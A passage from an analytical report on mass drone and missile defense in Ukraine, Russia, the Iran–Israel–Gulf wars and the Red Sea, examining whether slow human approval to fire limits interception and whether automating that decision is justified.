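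More crews would also help without any new autonomy. An interceptor company commander with the call sign Varshava told Ukrainska Pravda that Ukraine should first fill the defensive line with piloted crews and develop an all-weather interceptor, and only then talk about automation. His brigade shot down 276 Shaheds in January, a record for any Ukrainian unit. MaXon, however, cites bad weather as a reason to automate, because it makes manual flying much less effective. An autopilot can follow radar directions through cloud that a pilot can't see through, but the homing camera still needs a clear view of the target in the final approach.

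Remote piloting is another way to use scarce pilots. The Sting's maker says operators can fly it from up to several hundred kilometers away, according to UNITED24 Media. A pilot in a quiet region can then take over an interceptor where a raid is under way.

Remote flights also show that the radio link works often enough to be useful, although jamming is a threat. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) reports that Russia has begun putting jammers on Shaheds to defeat the cheaper interceptors. Homing plausibly helps against jamming, but it's hard to measure how much because Ukraine hasn't published how many interceptors it loses this way.

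The evidence for slow approval is the weakest of the three. Valerii Zarubin, co-founder of the drone company BlueBird Tech, says that people are approaching their physical limits against jets, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine develops AI-powered drones to intercept Shaheds* (2026). But he describes an operator who is pilot, targeting specialist and tactician at once, and a machine can do the piloting while a person still chooses the target. Zarubin expects people to set the rules while software carries out the interception.

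Hrytseniuk claims that Ukraine hits more Shaheds when the system doesn't wait for a person. Without a like-for-like comparison, the better results might instead come from newer drones or from software that steers better than a tired pilot.

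## How does Russia defend against mass drone attacks?

Russia also has to stop very large drone raids. On November 16, 2026, its defense ministry said it had shot down 1,336 Ukrainian drones overnight, its highest claim of the war, according to Associated Press' *Russia says its defenses intercepted over 1,300 Ukrainian drones* (2026). On other nights it claims far fewer, such as the 313 reported in August by Russian state media in Sputnik's *Russian Air Defenses Destroy 313 Ukrainian Drones Overnight* (2026). The raids have grown quickly, with Defence Blog's *Cheap drones are beating Russia’s billion-dollar air defenses* giving monthly totals of more than 3,000 drones in July 2025 and about 7,000 in March 2026. In May 2026 Russia claimed 8,973 interceptions, about 290 a day.

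Nobody outside the Russian military can check these numbers, and reports of them differ. The Moscow Times' *Russian Military Intercepts Record 1.2K Ukrainian Drones Overnight* (2026) lists the record before November as 1,214 drones, on October 29, while EconoTimes' *Russia Reports Record 1,336 Ukrainian Drones Downed Overnight* (2026) lists it as 1,254.

Russia also doesn't publish how many drones get through. Thomas Withington of RUSI offers a rule of thumb that 10% hit their targets, according to ABC News' *Russia fends off swarms of Ukrainian drones a day* (2026). If Russia did stop the 8,973 drones it claimed for May, and those were the other 90%, about 1,000 drones hit their targets that month. Defence Blog considers a rate of 20 to 30%, but applies it to the drones Russia says it stopped, which can't also have hit their targets.

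Ukrainian claims need the same caution. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, says its long-range strikes halved Russia's stock of Pantsirs, its main short-range air defense vehicle, in 2025. But *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (2025), a RUSI study that draws partly on interviews with Ukrainian officers, describes only limited losses of air defense systems over the whole war.

### How Ukraine gets drones through

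Ukraine mainly attacks oil and gas sites, which burn easily and are scattered across Russia. According to RUSI's *Four Years On* (2026), Ukraine launches hundreds of drones per wave, several times a week, and usually only a handful get through. The drones carry roughly 50 kilograms and fly very low at about 150 km/h. A recent attack hit a refinery in Omsk, about 2,500 kilometers from the border. A flight that long takes nearly 17 hours, so Russia had plenty of time to decide how to respond if it knew where the drones were.

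Many targets have no air defense, and Ukraine has become good at finding them. Defended targets are much harder to hit. The RUSI study on air defense production reports that about 10 drones in a salvo of 100 to 150 reach a protected site, where they often do little damage. To hit hardened targets, Ukraine has often needed to send more than 100 drones along one route to exhaust the defenses in that sector, followed by cruise missiles or larger drones. At $20,000 to $80,000 each, the first 100 drones cost $2 million to $8 million. The word "exhaust" suggests that Ukrainian planners mainly want to use up Russia's missiles, though a hundred drones on one route would also keep the crews busy.

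Figures from Moscow's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, allow a rough comparison of two raids. On the night of November 15 to 16, about 600 drones flew toward the Moscow region, and the defenses shot down 191 as they approached the city. The defenses shot down 63 of the 355 drones on approach on November 24, according to Meduza's *355 Ukrainian drones flew toward Moscow overnight* (2026). Sobyanin said most of the others fell far from the city.

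Therefore, 32% of the drones in the larger raid came close enough for the inner defenses to shoot down, compared with 18% in the smaller one. This increase would fit outer defenses that were nearing a limit, but they didn't hit a fixed ceiling, since they accounted for up to about 290 drones on the smaller night and up to about 410 on the larger one. Two nights are also too few to rule out other explanations, such as different routes or weather.

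The defense ministry's nightly count normally covers 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., according to RT's *Russia stops record number of Ukrainian drones overnight*. If the 191 drones had arrived evenly over those nine hours, they would have come about three minutes apart, which one officer could handle. Sobyanin gave no arrival times, so the drones may have come much closer together.

### Missile rings and the Pantsir

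Russia's air defense has layers. Long-range radars send data to the command system of the S-400, a long-range missile system. An engagement radar then tracks the targets precisely, and a command vehicle assigns each one to a launcher. The S-400's large missiles are effective, but a mass raid can saturate the batteries that fire them. Russia therefore puts short-range systems beside those batteries and around important sites to shoot down whatever gets through.

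The most common of these is the Pantsir, which carries guns and missiles on a truck, a tracked vehicle or a fixed mount. It has a crew of two or three and can attack four targets at once, according to *The Pantsyr System* (2025) by Rostec, the state corporation that makes it. A Russian arms export official told Janes that the camera system can automatically search for a target, lock on and track it, but can guide only one missile at a time. The radar can guide four. Pantsirs usually work in batteries of six, according to CSIS's *Pantsir S-1*.

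A standard Pantsir carries 12 missiles, so even if every missile hit, Russia would have needed 16 fully loaded vehicles to shoot down those 191 drones with missiles alone. Rostec's newer Pantsir-SMD-E carries up to 48 small, short-range missiles designed for mass drone attacks.

The capacity formula shows how these missiles could change what limits the defense. Suppose a Pantsir crew can follow drones for their last 15 kilometers, which take six minutes at 150 km/h. One operator who needs 20 seconds per decision can judge 18 drones in that time. With four firing channels and 30 seconds per engagement, the vehicle could engage 48, but it has only 12 standard missiles, so the number of missiles is the limit.

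If the small missiles reach half as far, the channels can engage 24 drones in the three minutes available. The operator can still start judging drones at 15 kilometers but has time for only 18, so the 36 extra missiles add only six interceptions. A second person approving targets would raise the total to 24. These decision and engagement times are assumptions, because Russia publishes neither.

For now, the supply of interceptor missiles seems to be the tighter limit. The RUSI study found in late 2025 that Russia was firing interceptors faster than it made them, especially for older systems and the Pantsir. In summer 2026, RUSI still described ammunition stocks as strained. Russia had moved systems deeper into the country to protect more sites, which left fewer near the front. Rostec delivered another batch of Pantsirs in August, including stationary ones (Fiorenza, 2026, *Russia receives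 another batch of Pantsir air defence systems*).

Russia also puts air defenses on towers. h.ua's *Росія заявила про збиття 1336 українських безпілотників за ніч* (2026) lists a report of 16 new towers around Vladimir Putin's residence at Valdai in October. Sensors on a tower can see over trees and buildings, which gives the crew more time. For example, if trees hide a low drone from a vehicle on the ground until it is five kilometers away, the crew might have two minutes, while a tower that extends the range to 15 kilometers would give them six.

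### Mobile groups and the Yolka

Like Ukraine, Russia uses mobile fire groups. A law Putin signed in November 2025 allows the military to call up reservists to protect refineries and other critical sites. Helicopters and, increasingly, fighter jets chase drones outside the areas that ground systems cover.

Russian troops also have the Yolka ("fir tree"), a small interceptor drone that a soldier fires from a pistol-like launcher. The soldier activates the interceptor with a key, releases the safety and pulls the trigger, according to a deputy platoon commander with the call sign Kazak in www1.ru's *Anti-aircraft gunners launch the "Yolka" drone interceptor with a regular key* (2026). RFE/RL reports that the operator locks the targeting system onto a target drone, and the interceptor then homes in by itself without a radio link. A person therefore chooses each target but can't call the interceptor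 back.

The Yolka interceptor drone is poorly suited to the long-range raids. According to Volynskyi (2026), in *OSINT analysts reveal details of Russian interceptor drone that reaches 200 km/h*, a manual that a Ukrainian analyst released lists small attack drones and bombers as the Yolka's main targets. Stopping a large long-range drone takes three or more Yolkas. The manual forbids using the Yolka in rain. The Yolka also has no night camera, and in November Moscow is dark for the defense ministry's whole nightly counting period.

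The Yolka's speed is another problem. It flies at up to 200 km/h and has a range of up to 1.6 kilometers, which it covers in 29 seconds at top speed. In that time it can close a gap of only 400 meters on a drone flying away at 150 km/h, so the soldier has to be almost under the drone's path and fire at the right moment.

### Jamming, phone networks and airports

Jamming brings down some of Ukraine's drones. Since spring 2025, Russian authorities have also repeatedly shut down mobile internet during drone alerts, because a drone with a SIM card can use the phone network to send video and receive commands. A shutdown also cuts off mobile internet for everyone in the area and, like Ukraine's jamming around Kyiv, doesn't affect drones on preset routes.

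Closing airports makes it easier for Russian air defense crews to identify drones. Airliners still fly over Russia, unlike over Ukraine, so a crew has to consider that an unknown track may be a passenger plane. On October 16, 2026, Russia restricted 22 airports, including all of Moscow's, according to h.ua. Once the aircraft already in the air have landed or left, a crew can judge a slow, low track more quickly. Officials decide on the closure once for a whole region, before anyone has to approve a shot.

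### Who authorizes fire

Russia publishes little about who approves an interception. The table separates what machines are known to do from what is known about permission to fire.

| Defense | Known automatic steps | Who authorizes fire |
|---|---|---|
| S-400 | Combining radar data, tracking | Not public; a command vehicle assigns targets to launchers |
| Pantsir | Search, lock-on, tracking, missile guidance | Not public; the crew has two or three people |
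| Mobile fire group | Homing, if it fires a shoulder-launched missile | A soldier fires; the rules on permission are not public |
| Yolka | Homing after lock-on | A soldier chooses the target and fires; the rules on permission are not public |
| Jamming and phone shutdowns | Affect every drone that relies on the signal | Officials or commanders, but not drone by drone |

Rostec advertises "fully automated operation" for the naval version of the Pantsir, but doesn't say whether this includes the decision to fire. The land version might have a similar mode, and crews might use it against large raids. No public account appears to settle either point.

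Russian specialists have said little in public about whether crews can approve shots fast enough. At a September 2025 seminar on counter-drone defense at the Moscow Power Engineering Institute, a speaker from the institute's military training center was more worried about detection. According to the transcript, *Противодействие беспилотным системам* (2025), he showed that radar may detect a drone with a very small echo too late to protect a site. Another speaker described automation spreading to the navigation, target selection and guidance of attacking drones.

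According to the RUSI study on air defense production, most Russian missile operators are trained contract soldiers, but some have made serious errors when isolated, exhausted or facing several threats at once. They have shot down friendly aircraft and, in December 2024, an Azerbaijani airliner. These cases show that pressure can lead people to fire at the wrong target, whereas the argument for automation is mostly about people firing too late.

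Russian crews have also become much better with practice. According to Ukrainian data in the same study, the share of Ukraine's American-made guided rockets that hit their targets fell from nearly 70% in 2022 to about 30% in 2023 and 2024, and often to around 8% in 2025. These rockets fly many times faster than a propeller drone, so the drop shows that Russia's combination of people and machines can deal with fast weapons, though better software may explain part of the improvement.

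### Why drones reached the Moscow refinery

On June 18, 2026, several Ukrainian drones reached the oil refinery in Kapotnya, inside Moscow, despite the Pantsir rings around the city. In *Три кольца "Панцирей"* (2026), Kochkina and Mikhailov report that mobile groups in the city also failed to stop them with Igla shoulder-fired missiles and Kalashnikov rifles.

Soldiers in the mobile groups saw the drones and decided to shoot, but missed or did too little damage, so the drones they fired at don't count as cases where approval was too slow. A rifle is a poor weapon against drones. If it can hit a drone up to 300 meters away, one that passes overhead at 150 km/h is in range for less than 15 seconds.

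The cause of the failure at the Pantsir rings is less clear. The crews may have detected the drones too late, run out of missiles, missed, or waited for permission. Only a wait for permission would support automating approval. Four days later, 24 Канал reported that Russia had responded by moving more Pantsirs to the refinery. That would help if the problem had been a lack of missiles or coverage, but much less if every crew had to wait for the same headquarters.

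A clearer case of crews lacking permission to fire came in the first days of the full-scale invasion. According to the RUSI study, Russian air defense crews had orders to treat everything in the air as friendly, and Ukrainian drones and aircraft struck Russian columns. The crews had weapons available, but commanders had decided in advance not to use them. An automatic system with the same orders would not have fired either.

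### Operation Spiderweb

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine avoided Russia's outer defenses by launching drones from trucks close to Russian air bases. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's security service hid small quadcopters under the roofs of wooden cabins on the trucks. The roofs opened by remote control, and the drones flew out to attack parked bombers and other aircraft. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones, each with its own pilot. The pilots controlled them over Russia's mobile phone network. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while US officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 and destroyed about 10.

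Each base faced few drones compared with the raids on Moscow, but they were hard to stop because they took off inside the area Russia was defending. A quadcopter flying at 60 km/h reaches a runway five kilometers away in five minutes. In that time the guards would have to notice it, recognize it as hostile and have a suitable weapon within reach. Long-range radars and missile rings designed for attacks from outside do little to help.

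Faster approval could have saved aircraft only where guards had already spotted the drones and had a weapon that could stop them. An automatic gun beside the runway might have reacted sooner, but the bases, some of them thousands of kilometers from the front, would have had to install one and leave it switched on in peacetime conditions while friendly aircraft took off and landed nearby.

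## What did Iran's barrages on Israel and the Gulf states show?

Iran has launched both ballistic missiles and drones in large numbers, and the missiles leave far less time for people to approve each interception. A missile fired from Iran reaches Israel in 12 to 15 minutes and the nearest Gulf states in three to ten, while a Shahed drone takes five to eight hours to reach Israel.

Most figures in the table come from JINSA, a Washington think tank that campaigns for closer US-Israeli military cooperation. *Forged Under Fire* (JINSA, 2025) covers the 2024 attacks, *Shielded by Fire* (Cicurel, 2025) covers June 2025, and *The Eroding Shield* (Cicurel, 2026) covers the first weeks of the 2026 war.

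| Attack | Ballistic missiles | Drones | Cruise missiles | Got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, April 13–14, 2024 | 110–130 | about 170 | 30 | 4–9 ballistic missiles |
| Israel, October 1, 2024 | about 200 | none | none | 35 to about 100 ballistic missiles |
| Israel, June 13–24, 2025 | 574 | about 1,100 | — | 49 ballistic missiles, 2 drones |
| Israel, the Gulf states and others, February 28 to late March 2026 | about 1,560 | about 3,770 | 28 | over 90 ballistic missiles, over 180 drones |

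The last column mixes different ways of counting. The 49 missiles in June 2025, for example, leave out any that fell in open country.

### April 2024: fighters meet the drones

Iran launched its drones first, its cruise missiles several hours later and its ballistic missiles last, so that all three would arrive together. Two days later, a speaker in the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *A Historic Watershed Moment for Missile Defense* (2024) said Iran was trying to make it harder for the defenders to tell the weapons apart and coordinate their response.

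The defenders disrupted the timing by flying east to meet the slower weapons. Fighters from Israel, the United States, Britain, France, Jordan and Saudi Arabia shot down drones and cruise missiles before any reached Israel. Israeli aircraft shot down about half of them. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the region, coordinated the air forces from Qatar. CENTCOM's *Defense of Israel Activities Update* (2024) claims that US forces destroyed more than 80 drones and at least six ballistic missiles, including seven drones and one missile on the ground in Yemen.

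JINSA argues that Israel would not have had time to engage everything if the drones and cruise missiles had reached its borders at the same time as the ballistic missiles. The coalition spread its engagements over several hours by using Saudi and Jordanian airspace.

For *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks*, Stein (2025) interviewed US personnel who took part. Planners predicted the drones' routes and set up three corridors, each with four fighters. The eight F-15Es carried eight missiles each and the four F-16s carried six each, for a total of 88 missiles against a raid of about 200 drones and cruise missiles.

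At the start, a crew might have about 20 targets on its radar. A Shahed flies low and about as fast as a car on a highway, so crews first had to rule out traffic by checking a moving map for roads and an infrared camera for headlights. They also made sure the rules of engagement allowed the shot, then fired and started on the next target.

The jets used up their missiles within 20 minutes, so an F-15E that took the full 20 minutes fired one every two and a half minutes on average. Although the crews checked each target separately, they still ran out of missiles before they ran out of targets, and they passed the remaining drones to fresh jets. Pilots could also let some drones pass, then turn round and catch them later. At base, debris from ballistic missile interceptions fell while ground crews refueled and rearmed the jets.

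With more ammunition, the crew's time could become the limit on how many drones a fighter can shoot down. The US Air Force has since fitted some fighters with 42 small guided rockets in addition to eight missiles. At the pace of April 2024, a crew would need just over two hours to fire all 50, and a Shahed covers about 385 kilometers in that time. But the pilot has to hold a laser on the target for each rocket, so much of the delay could come from aiming rather than from deciding whether to fire.

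Ground defenses can run out even sooner. At al-Tanf, a US base near where Syria, Jordan and Iraq meet, the Coyote interceptor system had two missiles ready to fire. The operator had to fire both at a single target, and reloading took about 45 minutes, so the launcher would be empty if a second drone arrived in that time.

The coalition divided the work mostly by keeping its members apart. According to Stein, the US Army, Navy and Air Force fought largely separately once the shooting began and had no common way to share data. Israeli pilots used a different radio frequency from the Americans and kept to their own airspace. JINSA gives a more favorable account, in which CENTCOM combined radar data from several countries and passed it on in real time. Headquarters may have had a good shared radar picture that many crews never saw. Separate zones presumably let crews fire without first asking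 one another, because commanders had already decided who would defend each area.

Only Israel and the United States could stop the ballistic missiles. At least half failed on the way, which left roughly 55 to 65. Israel's long-range Arrow system destroyed most of those, and US ships and a Patriot battery stopped a few. Four missiles hit Nevatim air base, and one of them cratered a runway. Falling debris badly injured a girl in southern Israel.

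An Israeli military spokesman claimed that the defenders had intercepted 99% of the missiles and drones (Fetter and Wright, 2025, *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?*). CSIS's *The Iran-Israel Air Conflict, One Week In* points out that that figure may include missiles that failed on their own or fell on uninhabited land. The defenders stopped 85% of about 60 threatening ballistic missiles if nine got through, or 93% if only four did.

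### October 2024: missiles that Israel let fall

Six months later Iran sent only ballistic missiles, which gave the defenders minutes instead of hours to respond and left most of the coalition's fighter jets without a role. US destroyers reportedly made about a dozen attempts to intercept missiles and stopped six. Israel said it had intercepted "a large number" but gave no figure. A falling booster killed a Palestinian man in the West Bank.

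Estimates of how many missiles hit vary widely. JINSA put the number at about 35, while officials told Cicurel that about 100 had struck Israeli bases. FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* counts 44 or 45, including 32 at Nevatim, and describes Nevatim as a case of saturation. In its account, Iran aimed more missiles at the base than its defenses could engage and coordinated the launches so that the Israelis had no time to reload.

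JINSA gives a different reason. Israel was short of Arrow interceptors, so it protected cities and critical infrastructure and let missiles land on more remote air bases. Commanders had already moved aircraft out of danger and expected repairs to cost less than interceptors. FPRI puts the price of an Arrow-3 at about $4 million, so firing one at each of the 32 missiles that hit Nevatim would have cost about $128 million. One of those missiles hit a hardened shelter for F-35s, but none damaged an aircraft.

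Both explanations may be partly true. Neither depends on slow human approval, since the defenders either had no interceptor ready or chose to save it.

Israel's choice also shows that people can make the hardest part of the decision in advance. Commanders had time before the attack to decide which places to protect and which to leave undefended. After launch, the defenders mainly had to work out where each missile would land and apply those priorities. Ballistic missiles are also easier to identify than drones, because no airliner or friendly fighter follows the same path.

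### June 2025: 322 attempts

During the 12-day war in June 2025, Iran fired an average of 48 ballistic missiles a day. Israeli aircraft were attacking the launchers, and no single salvo was as large as the one in October. Israeli officials told JINSA that 532 missiles threatened Israel. The United States and Israel tried to intercept 322 and succeeded with 273.

The defenders stopped 85% of the missiles they tried to stop, but only 51% of those that threatened Israel. Most of the others probably failed in flight or fell in open areas. About 9% hit populated areas, infrastructure or bases. Over the whole war, missiles killed at least 31 people and injured more than 3,000.

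Subtracting the 273 interceptions from the 322 interception attempts leaves 49, which is also the number of damaging hits. If the counts are independent, the defenders fired at every missile that did damage, so late approval doesn't explain any of those hits. But someone may have calculated the number of attempts by adding interceptions and hits, in which case the match doesn't show whether anyone fired at those 49 missiles.

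Drones did much less damage. Israel stopped 473, its partners stopped 160, and only two entered Israel. The rest, nearly half of those launched, failed on the way.

Israeli and US forces coordinated more closely than in 2024. Arrow's software combined information from the different systems and recommended which unit should fire at which target, and in what order. US personnel worked at every level of the Israeli air force's command, and the two militaries had prepared many responses beforehand. Cicurel does not say how often officers changed the recommendations or how long they took to accept them.

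The crews used two patterns of fire. In "shoot-look-shoot", they fired one interceptor, checked the result, and fired again only if it had missed. In "shoot-shoot-look", they fired two before checking. The second pattern uses more interceptors but takes less time, and one approval can cover both shots.

Iran's waves after June 18 were smaller than its earlier ones but had higher hit rates. If the larger waves had overloaded officers, the hit rate should have fallen when the waves shrank. Cicurel instead points to heavier and more accurate missiles, cluster warheads, and more attacks on cities. A missile aimed at a city is also more likely to count as a hit than one that lands on empty ground inside an air base.

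### 2026: attacks on the Gulf states

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Iran responded by firing at more than a dozen countries, with the heaviest attacks at the start. On March 1 alone, it fired 867 drones and 339 missiles at the Gulf states, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf*. Over the next week, the daily total was between 190 and 392. Iran aimed more than half of all the weapons in those eight days at the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

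By March 30, Iran had launched almost 1,200 ballistic missiles and 4,000 Shaheds at the Gulf states, and the defenders had used at least 2,400 interceptors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sustained Iran Missile Attacks Add Pressure on US to Defend Gulf* (2026). The launch figures come from incomplete official reports. If the defenders had fired all those interceptors at ballistic missiles, they would have used about two per missile.

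This is plausible because the Gulf states generally keep their Patriots for missiles. They use helicopters, planes and short-range defenses against drones, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*.

After three days of war, the UAE reported intercepting 94% of drones and 92% of ballistic and cruise missiles, according to *War Comes to the Gulf* (Dent, Eisenstadt and colleagues, 2026). By the ceasefire on April 8, its official count of interceptions was 2,256 drones, 537 ballistic missiles and 26 cruise missiles. In *The UAE's First Sustained Air Defense Stress Test*, Fainberg and Fadlon describe rates "consistently above 95%" for drones and ballistic missiles throughout, which does not fit the UAE's own early figures. They also warn that censorship makes the rates hard to verify.

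These rates have other limits. CSIS found that for at least two weeks after March 9, the UAE published only detections, not interceptions. It is also unclear whether the Gulf states' totals include weapons that US forces shot down. Any drone that no sensor detected would be missing from the counts of both detections and interceptions. Even a successful interception can do harm, and Dent and colleagues thought debris caused much of the early damage in the Gulf.

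Drones made twice as many hits as ballistic missiles across the region, and Cicurel concludes that drones were far harder to detect and stop. But Iran also launched more than twice as many drones. About 5% of the drones hit something, compared with about 6% of the ballistic missiles, so these totals don't show that an individual drone was more likely to get through.

Detection was still a serious problem. Iran struck a $1.1 billion early-warning radar in Qatar and the radar of a missile defense battery in Jordan. Radars built to watch high altitudes can't reliably detect low-flying Shahed drones, which probably helped Iran hit some of these radars. Losing a radar shortens the warning for every battery that uses its data, and poorer tracking can make crews fire more interceptors at each target.

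In the first two weeks, 3% of the ballistic missiles fired at Israel hit populated areas. From March 13 to 22 the average hit rate was about 27%, although Iran was firing far fewer missiles. More than half the missiles carried cluster warheads, which scatter 24 to 80 small bombs over several miles. Israeli officials reportedly admitted that the military was choosing not to shoot down some of these bombs, to save interceptors. In other cases, interceptors missed. On March 21, several attempts to shoot down two missiles with large warheads failed, and the missiles injured nearly 200 people in Dimona and Arad.

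The ceasefire ended when fighting resumed in the summer, and by July the fighting had used up more interceptors (Finley, 2026, *Recent fighting with Iran further draws down key US air defense stockpiles*). On November 15, Bahrain issued its first nationwide alert in months (Vujanovic, 2026, *Bahrain intercepts Iranian attacks after first nationwide alert in months*). Iran said it had sent six drones at a US air defense radar there (The Irish Times, 2026, *Bahrain intercepts Iranian aerial attacks as Tehran says it attacked US base*). Three days later, Gulf states were again intercepting missiles and drones from Iran and its Houthi allies in Yemen while diplomats tried to end the war (Alashray, 2026, *Iran attacks US bases in Gulf countries despite diplomatic efforts*).

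### How far the interceptors ran down

Interceptors usually cost much more than the drones they destroy. The Washington Institute priced the missiles that fighter jets fired in April 2024 at $500,000 to $1 million each, which is 10 to 50 times the price of a drone. A Patriot missile costs $4 million, or 80 to 200 times the price of a drone. Ukrainian interceptor drones can cost less than the drones they destroy, and Gulf states have tried to buy them.

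The costs of attack and defense are much closer for ballistic missiles. Cicurel estimates that Iran's missile attacks in June 2025 cost it $1.1 billion to $6.6 billion, while the defense cost $2.9 billion to $4.3 billion and prevented about $15 billion in property damage. A rich country may be willing to pay that much, but it is still limited by how many interceptors factories have built.

In those 12 days the United States fired more than 150 interceptors from THAAD, its land-based system against ballistic missiles at high altitude. That was about a quarter of its stock. The 2026 war used far more. A CSIS estimate in *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026) gives these figures for the 39 days before the April ceasefire:

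| US interceptor | Stock before the war | Fired | Share of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | 2,330 | 1,060–1,430 | 45–61% |
| THAAD | about 360 | 190–290 | 53–81% |

Before the war, the manufacturer made about 620 of the newest Patriot missiles and 96 THAAD interceptors a year. At those rates, replacing what US forces fired would take roughly two years for Patriot and two to three for THAAD, even if no other customer received any. By the end of July, a think tank estimated that the US Patriot stock had fallen by about 65%, according to ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026).

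The Gulf states' interceptor stocks fell unevenly. In March, Cicurel estimated that Bahrain might have used 87% of its Patriot missiles, the UAE and Kuwait about 75%, and Qatar roughly 40%. Saudi Arabia might have used only about 10% of its various interceptors. The estimates depend on uncertain figures for prewar stocks, but they show how one country could run out while its neighbor still had plenty.

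### Were the operators overloaded?

Published accounts attribute many of the hits to causes other than slow approval of interceptions. Crews at Dimona and Arad fired interceptors but missed. Israel deliberately let missiles land in October 2024 and did not try to intercept some cluster bombs in 2026. In the Gulf, some drones flew too low for radar to detect.

Analysts may also find shortages of interceptors partly because interceptors are easier to count. Analysts have prices, production figures and videos of launches, while only the militaries know how long an officer took to approve a shot. Cicurel lists damaged sensors, crowded airspace, Iranian tactics and falling stocks among the strains on the defense, but not slow approval. That omission is weaker evidence than a record of decision times would be.

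If any officers were overloaded, it was most likely during the opening attacks on the Gulf. Spread evenly over the day, the 339 missiles of March 1 would have come about four minutes apart, but Iran presumably fired many together. With five minutes' warning, an officer as quick as the one in the invented battery could judge at most 15 missiles, and fewer if the interceptor needed part of that time to reach its target. But several countries and many batteries shared the work, and the UAE's reported 92% interception rate against missiles covers those first days. Kuwaiti crews shot down three US F-15Es on March 1, which suggests confusion, but their error was firing when they should have held back, rather than failing to approve interceptions in time.

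Approval between countries could also have been slow. In January 2026, CENTCOM opened a joint air defense cell in Qatar and placed US officers in Gulf command centers to speed up shared decisions. Two months later, Cicurel was still urging CENTCOM to formalize arrangements for the best-placed battery to fire, whichever country was under attack. If a missile got through because a Saudi battery lacked permission to defend Bahrain, it would count under the check as a failure to decide in time. The governments could fix that by agreeing on permission beforehand, without automating anything.

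High interception rates don't prove that people approved each shot fast enough. The Gulf states have not said how often their crews used Patriot's automatic mode. If the batteries fired automatically during the heaviest attacks, the UAE's 92% interception rate is weak evidence of how well human approval would have worked.

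## How did warships in the Red Sea decide when to fire?

In October 2023 the Houthis, an Iranian-backed group in Yemen, began firing drones and missiles at merchant ships and warships in the Red Sea. Over the next 15 months, they made 140 attacks on merchant ships and 170 on US Navy ships, according to Defense One's *Shore-based analysts help US warships fine-tune for imminent Red Sea combat* (2025). US forces shot down 480 of their drones. On average, the Houthis attacked a US warship every two or three days, and all the American ships and aircraft in the region together shot down about one drone a day.

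Several captains told reporters how long their crews had to react, which air defense officers on land rarely do, and the times were very short. But dealing with one missile in 20 seconds is a different problem from judging 20 drones, and there is much more evidence from the Red Sea about the first problem.

### In the combat information center

An American crew fights from the combat information center, a dim room full of screens. Ziezulewicz (2025) interviewed current and former officers for *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships*. Between 10 and 20 sailors are on watch under a tactical action officer. Those responsible for air warfare flag incoming missiles and approve firing orders, while others match electronic signals to contacts or watch for ships and submarines. Everyone wears a headset, typically with a different conversation in each ear.

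The British equivalent is the operations room. The Royal Navy's *Diamond downs drone number nine in her third action* (2024) describes one interception. On a Saturday night in January 2024, the destroyer HMS Diamond detected a drone moving from land towards the Gulf of Aden, and an able seaman tracked it. After the team judged it a threat, the air warfare officer, a lieutenant commander, had to decide whether to fire. A broadcast warned the crew, the ship launched a Sea Viper missile, and the seaman and the officer watched on their screens as it hit the drone seconds later.

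The captain did not have to give the order, but was probably in the operations room and could presumably have stopped the shot. Forces News reports that the captain is there when Diamond fires these missiles at night.

One serving officer told Ziezulewicz that a missile from Yemen is obvious from its origin and speed, but that drones "just act like airplanes", which may be friendly. When a contact is unclear, the tactical action officer does a "hook and look", which means selecting the track on the screen and working out what it is. A former destroyer commander said this was hard with a couple of aircraft, really hard with 15, and "very, very hard" with 15 aircraft plus missiles and drones.

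Crews can also lose an identification they have already made. If a drone and a friendly jet are at the same bearing and range but different heights, a sailor or the radar system may swap their labels. Ships in a group share tracks over a data link and have to agree on what each track is. According to the former commander, someone can force a label onto a track across the whole network even if another ship disagrees. During an attack in December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter, and investigators had to work out what its crew had seen.

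### Who already had permission

The admiral who led the strike group around the aircraft carrier Dwight D. Eisenhower let his commanders, including each ship's commander, fire without asking him for "batteries release", the permission to fire. He explained in *Ike Carrier Strike Group and Red Sea Crisis* (2024) that when missiles and drones came in salvos, the problem was "too complex and too fast for one person to manage". His commanders knew his intent and could act on it. One of them ran air and missile defense for the whole area.

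Captains in turn relied on their watch officers. Commander Jeremy Robertson, who led the destroyer USS Carney, said he needed "100% confidence" in his tactical action officers (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). He didn't describe the orders he left them, but a sleeping captain could hardly have approved a shot in 20 seconds, so the officer on watch presumably had authority to fire. Robertson also said the crew used "pre-planned responses" (Stancy, *Inside the USS Carney’s harrowing and unprecedented deployment*), in which the crew decides in advance what to do about a given kind of threat and then only has to recognize it.

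Commanders also divided up the airspace. A later strike group commander said in Warrior Maven's *US Navy Commander Says Red Sea Combat Is Refining New Warfare Doctrine* that restricted zones and airspace rules let crews manage the fight without spending a lot of time "sorting things out".

Ukrainian officers had improvised the same kind of delegation in 2022, but the Navy arranged it before the attack.

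The Eisenhower group's military lawyer writes in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Interoperability Lessons from the Red Sea* that unresolved questions about who could attack targets on land, and when, caused confusion and unnecessary delay. Those questions concerned strikes on launchers and other targets ashore, not shooting down weapons already in the air.

### American and European crews

The European Union started its own mission, Operation Aspides, in February 2024. Its rules allowed ships to use force only in direct defense of merchant vessels or the mission's own forces. The US-led Operation Prosperity Guardian worked alongside American and British strikes on Yemen, and its ships often had advance authority to fire.

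*Decision-Making and Cultural Factors in Combat* (Simoneau-Byrne, Saliou and colleagues, 2025) used interviews and questionnaires to compare how officers from the participating navies made decisions. American and British crews rated their freedom to engage more highly, citing flatter command structures and authority granted in advance. Southern European crews, especially Italian and Spanish ones, described more centralized decisions and relied heavily on direct confirmation from national authorities. French and Italian officers reported hesitating in combined operations with US forces because the two sides interpreted the rules of engagement differently.

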